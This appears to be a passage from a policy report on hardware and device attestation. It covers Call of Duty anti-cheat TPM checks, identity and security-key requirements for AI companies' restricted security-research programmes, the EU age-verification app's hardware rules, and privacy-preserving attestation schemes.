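The trade in cheats offers some evidence from outside Activision's own statistics. *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters* (Parreno, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Activision had a legal demand delivered to a seller in Ohio whose *Call of Duty* cheats cost up to £79.99 a quarter. So people were still selling cheats nine months after the requirement took effect, though one seller's price doesn't show whether cheats had become scarcer or worse. Activision said it had pursued 375 resellers and that 30 sellers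 had closed. If cheating has fallen, legal pressure may be part of the reason.

A fair test would compare similar groups of players with and without attestation, using the same method to find cheaters in both. Activision has not published such a comparison. Comparing the separate pools would not be a fair test, because cheaters are more likely to fail the check and be placed in the same pool.

Some cheaters use methods that attestation doesn't cover. Activision wrote in December 2025 that after it closed a flaw that unlocked rewards instantly, cheaters paid for other people or bots to build up their accounts. Others plug in a device that alters the signals from their controller to steady their aim. The computer's software is unchanged, so its start-up record looks normal, and Activision checks the timing and consistency of the inputs to detect the device. Nearly two thirds of the players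 it temporarily banned for using such devices came back without them. Many shops sell the devices, and some buyers thought they were allowed, so an explanation may have worked as well as a ban.

For *Modern Warfare 4*, Activision is adding a defence that doesn't depend on the player's computer. Wallhacks work because the server sends each computer the positions of opponents the player cannot see. With server culling, the server withholds some of those positions, which should leave a wallhack with less to show (Silva, in *Call of Duty*). Anthropic does something similar when it gives customers a suggested patch but no direct access to the model that wrote it.

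### Honest players who fail

Some PCs fail attestation even though their owners have turned on everything Activision asks for. Certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware return an error during the check, while the computer's own tools show the TPM as enabled. In September 2025, Activision said that some motherboard makers had not released a fix, and advised players to contact the manufacturer's support. It still listed the problem in June 2026. Activision reports its findings to manufacturers but can't fix the firmware itself.

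Other players would need a new computer or a different operating system. Fragster lists an eighth-generation Intel or AMD Ryzen 2000 processor as the minimum, with a built-in or separate TPM. TechSpot says the requirements effectively tie both *Black Ops 7* and *Battlefield 6* to Windows, which excludes Linux players, including owners of the Steam Deck, a popular handheld console. Activision said in February that most of its players' PCs already complied, but did not say how many did not.

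## Who is shut out by device requirements

Activision's device check keeps Linux users from playing a game. A similar rule at an AI company could cost an independent security researcher some of her income and leave flaws she would have reported in other people's software. But so far, OpenAI and Anthropic bar people outright mainly for working alone or living in certain countries, and the only hardware either company requires an individual to buy is a security key. Device checks have shut out more people on phones, and in Europe such checks may eventually also reach ordinary AI services.

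### People who work alone

A self-employed researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access but has no regular route to the tiers above them. Blue customers still get Astra's standard safeguards, though OpenAI is working on relaxing them for this group. Anthropic Pro subscribers with Defense Access must buy usage credits to run any Mythos model.

These limits hurt freelance penetration testers more than open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic, a maintainer who wants to review her code and repair known flaws can do so with the generally available models. A freelance tester's individual approval covers her own research and bug bounties, but client work needs a separate approval, and Anthropic asks on the form which company officer is signing off. She also can't use her client's Red Team Access, because Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply for themselves.

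Setting up a company may help her. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires a small testing firm without recognised credentials to have a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with offensive security certificates, so a one-woman firm would not qualify by this route. But a firm is exempt from those conditions if it has recently been credited, in its own name, with finding a published flaw, so she could report her next discovery as the company's. She would also have to declare that the company runs background checks, presumably on her.

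OpenAI requires individuals seeking access to turn on Advanced Account Security, but does not offer it to accounts with an email address on a domain that an organisation has verified and claimed. A lecturer who signed up with her university address may have to open a personal account or persuade the university to apply.

The companies' guides to the two programmes don't give the number of applicants, approvals or refusals. Anthropic's published target times for decisions are two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team reviews. OpenAI could measure the effect of its rule requiring a key fairly easily, since applicants must finish the account-security steps before they can start the identity check. Counting the people in each country who stop at that point would show how many the rule deters.

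### Where people live and what they can afford

A researcher in an excluded country can't gain access by buying better hardware. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region, though people it cannot approve may still use ChatGPT. Anthropic may ban an account after an identity check if it was created from an unsupported location, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Such rules keep out defenders as well as some criminals. A hospital in an excluded country faces the same attackers as any other, and its staff may have to protect it with an open-weight model.

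OpenAI's discounted pair of security keys costs $68, which is cheap for a consultancy in London or New York, and a researcher who already owns a suitable key need not buy another. The paid plan will probably cost more than the keys over a year. A student or volunteer maintainer in a poorer country may be unable to afford both the keys and the plan, and delivery and import duty can add a good deal to the price. The cheapest arrangement, a single physical key with no backup, is also the riskiest, because a user who loses the key can lose her approved access too.

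Requiring an inspection of the machine would exclude more people than requiring a security key, which works with an old laptop and with Linux. Google estimated that its one-year update rule would cut "strong" results on Android by about 14.5 per cent, which gives a rough idea of the scale for phones. The people affected probably include many who cannot afford a newer phone.

### The EU age-verification app

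The European Commission has built a free, open-source phone app that lets people show a website that they are old enough without giving their name or date of birth. On April 15, 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called it "technically ready" and told the big platforms they had "no more excuses", according to King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026). Security researchers reported flaws within hours. The app shares its technical foundations with the digital identity wallets that EU countries are introducing, so its hardware rules matter beyond age checks.

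The argument over hardware had begun in July 2025, when a Reddit user noticed a statement in the project's files that later versions would check phones with Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest. Biometric Update explained that Android users would then need a Google account, Google's app store and a version of Android that Google licenses. Scytáles, the app's developer, replied that the checks would not depend on Google or Apple. PPC Land reported that the maintainers also described Play Integrity as only one possible method.

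The dispute resumed in August 2026, when a maintainer of the EU age verification project wrote that hardware-bound attestation was "a requirement of this project, not an implementation detail", according to Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation*. The requirement is meant to stop people from copying a credential or using it in an altered app. Without it, one adult could give copies of a proof of age to a whole school.

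"Hardware-bound attestation" covers checks with very different effects, which the table separates.

| Check | The project's position | Effect on a GrapheneOS user |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in protected hardware | Required where the phone has such hardware | Her phone can do this |
| Play Integrity | Left to whoever deploys the app | Her phone fails |
| Approved app | Issuers are expected to serve only apps on a Commission list | An app she compiled herself may not get a credential |

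The hardware requirement is modest by itself. The app needs Android 10 (API level 29), released in 2019. The project's production guide on ageverification.dev recommends StrongBox, a separate security chip, but accepts the ordinary trusted execution environment that many more phones have. Android's hardware attestation also works on alternative operating systems, as Micay, a GrapheneOS developer, pointed out in 2023.

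GrapheneOS nevertheless predicts that the scheme will "lock people into using iOS or Google certified Android", in a post quoted in *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation*, a forum thread with the same title as Linuxiac's article. The table suggests that this depends on whether countries add Play Integrity. They have some reason to add it, because in an age-checking system described by Yivi, which makes an identity wallet, an altered app could submit a false birth date and still receive a valid credential. Storing the key safely would not prevent this, because the app submits the false date before the issuer signs the credential.

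Android's hardware attestation is an alternative to Play Integrity. It can also tie a key to a particular app, as Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* describes. A country could combine this with its own list of acceptable operating systems that includes GrapheneOS.

For age verification, hardware attestation makes mass copying harder, but a willing adult can still scan a code for a child. GrapheneOS's further claim that it "won't achieve anything" therefore goes too far. In *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea*, Babenhauserheide (2026) objects to the purpose of attestation. He calls the design security "against users" because people's own phones must stop them from copying data about themselves.

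The scheme has no app for desktop Linux. Linux users can still take part by visiting a website and scanning a code with a supported phone, but people without such a phone cannot take part this way.

In August the maintainers kept the hardware requirement, invited alternative designs and promised a security review and a threat model. The requirement became more important on September 17, when the Commission proposed to ban children under 13 from social media, require parental supervision until 15, and enforce both rules through its own app, according to Slashdot's *To Enforce Its Proposed Social Media Ban for 450 Million Pre-Teens* (2026). *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reported that the proposal, the KIDS Act, would also cover app stores, games and AI services. The proposal is not yet law. By late November, Estonia had rejected age limits and Germany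 had doubts about making parents prove custody, according to *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

If the law passes in this form, a European could need an approved phone to use an ordinary chatbot, even if no AI company chose to check devices. Whether this happens depends on the final law, which other proofs of age it accepts, and the checks each country adds to the app.

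### Dependence on Google and Apple

Some Europeans object more to who controls the hardware than to the hardware itself. In a discussion quoted by Tsai, a user called TheLastProject warned that Play Integrity and App Attest would deepen the EU's dependence on the United States. Danny Lämmerhirt, writing for the Dutch organisation Waag, applies the argument to identity wallets, saying that Europe risks making society dependent on private companies by building these checks into public services. Holwerda (2026), in *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple*, quotes him and adds that no essential service should require an iPhone or Google's Android.

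Germany's planned wallet raises this concern in practice. *Question regarding Android App Attestation* quotes the wallet's documents as stating that it cannot be used without Google Play services, and asks why hardware attestation of the key would not be enough. The German interior ministry (BMI) states in its *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* that it aims for keys for official identification to withstand attackers of a specified ability. That explains why the ministry wants strong evidence about phones, but Google Play services are only one way to get it.

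A service that relies on one company's device check also has to follow that company's timetable. Google announced in 2022 that Play Integrity would replace an older check, SafetyNet, and had fully shut SafetyNet down by January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Apps that still used SafetyNet had to change.

Replacing Google with a European body would resolve the sovereignty concern but would not necessarily help smaller competitors. GrapheneOS opposes Unified Attestation, the rival European scheme, and urged developers to boycott it in March 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Accepting GrapheneOS through Android's hardware attestation helps a competing operating system, but the evidence still depends on Google's root key.

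Google's phone check for suspected bots could spread competition problems to the web. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) warns that the check will let companies block independent versions of Android. It had not shut out users of one such version, GrapheneOS, when the GrapheneOS project commented on it.

The sovereignty objection is weaker against an AI company than against a public identity system. A Dutch researcher who uses Claude already depends on an American company, and on the US government's permission for its strongest models. The competition objection applies to both. If Anthropic accepted only Play Integrity for phones, it would help Google against GrapheneOS, even if it didn't mean to.

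### How attestation could link a person's accounts

Suppose the researcher has an OpenAI account in her own name and uses a pseudonymous account at another company to report flaws. If her laptop uses the same attestation key with both companies, they can match the accounts by comparing public keys. *Wallet Attestation*, part of the rules for Italy's identity wallet, warns that a public key may be used for tracking and recommends that each wallet be able to obtain several attestations with different keys.

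Security keys mostly avoid the problem, because they use a different key pair for each website and share their attestation key with a large batch of other devices. Revoking a stolen attestation key therefore also shuts out the honest owners of other devices that share it.

Direct anonymous attestation, which the TPM standard supports, deals with this differently. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, gives the chip a credential for a secret number *f* that stays inside it. The chip can then prove that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. A service can also ask for a pseudonym, which in simplified form is

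*P* = *H*(service's name)^*f*

where *H* converts the name into a number in a system that makes it easy to raise a number to a power but infeasible to work out the power afterwards. The researcher's laptop always gives OpenAI the same *P* and gives Anthropic a different one. OpenAI can ban that laptop, or limit how many accounts it opens, but the two companies cannot match their lists.

For the same reason, OpenAI cannot warn Anthropic about a laptop that OpenAI has banned. If an attacker extracts *f* from a chip and somebody publishes it, every service can calculate the corresponding *P* and refuse it. Until then, nobody can tell which chip to revoke. A service might still notice sign-ins under one *P* from many places at once, but only if it asks for a pseudonym.

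Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens, separates checking the device from visiting the website. One company checks the device and an issuer signs a token, which the device later spends at a website. To stop the issuer from recognising the token, the device hides it during signing. In a simplified version using RSA, the device picks a token *t* and a random number *r*. The issuer has a public number *e* and a private number *d*, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by another public number:

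1. The device sends *t* × *r*^*e*.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns *t*^*d* × *r*.
3. The device divides by *r* and keeps *t*^*d*, a valid signature on *t*.

The issuer has never seen *t*, so it cannot connect the token with the device when the website receives the token. But if the visitor misbehaves, neither the issuer nor the website can work out which device to ban. The issuer can only limit how many tokens each device gets and make them expire soon.

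The EU app also uses short-lived credentials. Babenhauserheide notes that each can be used only once and that people must get new ones every three months. The specification recommends but does not require zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a person prove her age without revealing anything else, and it leaves revocation for later. He infers that neither feature will be built, but that does not follow from the specification. The three-month limit partly substitutes for revocation, because a stolen credential eventually expires.

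OpenAI and Anthropic check individual applicants' identity documents for their restricted programmes, so the researcher cannot be anonymous to them there. She could still benefit from a separate pseudonym for each company. Privacy Pass would be more useful for an ordinary chatbot whose operator only wants to keep out bots. But it would not help a GrapheneOS user whom the issuer refuses to vouch for. In a post quoted by Tsai, GrapheneOS made a similar complaint about Apple's use of Privacy Pass to bring attestation to the web.

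### Ways to widen access

OpenAI already accepts several roots of trust for security keys, since members can choose among manufacturers. A provider that checked phones or laptops could similarly accept Google's verdict, a hardware attestation from a listed alternative system, or a certificate from an employer that manages Linux machines. Each addition would add another set of keys that might leak, so the provider would have to track more revocations.

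A provider could also offer a route that avoids the device check. Mozilla uses Play Integrity in Firefox for Android to keep bots away from some of its costly servers, but does not need it from users who sign in with a Mozilla account, according to an explanation quoted in *Mozilla Added Google Play Integrity to Firefox for Android*. Users who sign in give up some anonymity instead. In *Use Android Hardware Attestation instead of Google Play Integrity API*, celenity asks Mozilla why it did not choose Android's standard hardware attestation.

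OpenAI offers keys at a discount. Neither company's programme guide mentions free or loaned keys, although pairs for 1,000 researchers would cost only $68,000 at the discounted price. A non-profit could lend keys out, and borrowers could erase their credentials by resetting the keys before returning them. This would help people who cannot afford a key, but not those in excluded regions.

A supervised remote workspace could help a researcher whose own computer would fail a device check. The provider would run the model and the testing tools on a machine it controlled, and she would sign in through her browser with a security key, using an old laptop or any version of Linux. She would need a reliable connection, and the provider might see flaws she had not yet reported. Malware on her laptop could still record the screen. RUSI's report recommended restricted workspaces for outside evaluators,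 but neither company's guide offers one to individual members.

Institutions can already sponsor their own people to some extent. Anthropic lets universities and non-profits apply as organisations, and those that meet the conditions can use the higher tiers. Everyone they add to those tiers must belong to the team named in the application and meet the security requirements, so they cannot simply add a talented outsider. A non-profit could perhaps form a named team of independent researchers and supply their laptops. It would be responsible for what they did with the model, so it would probably want to choose them carefully.

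Appeals are the least developed of these measures. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and Forrester reports that people can appeal if they think Anthropic disabled their account by mistake. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. After fixing a technical fault in its verification system, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and told people to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

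OpenAI could tell a rejected applicant whether the problem was her region, her document or her key, and let a second person review the case, without giving a detailed explanation that could teach a fraudster what to change. If providers begin to attest laptops, they will need such a review for customers like the *Call of Duty* players whose TPM firmware returned an error, because only the manufacturer can repair that fault.
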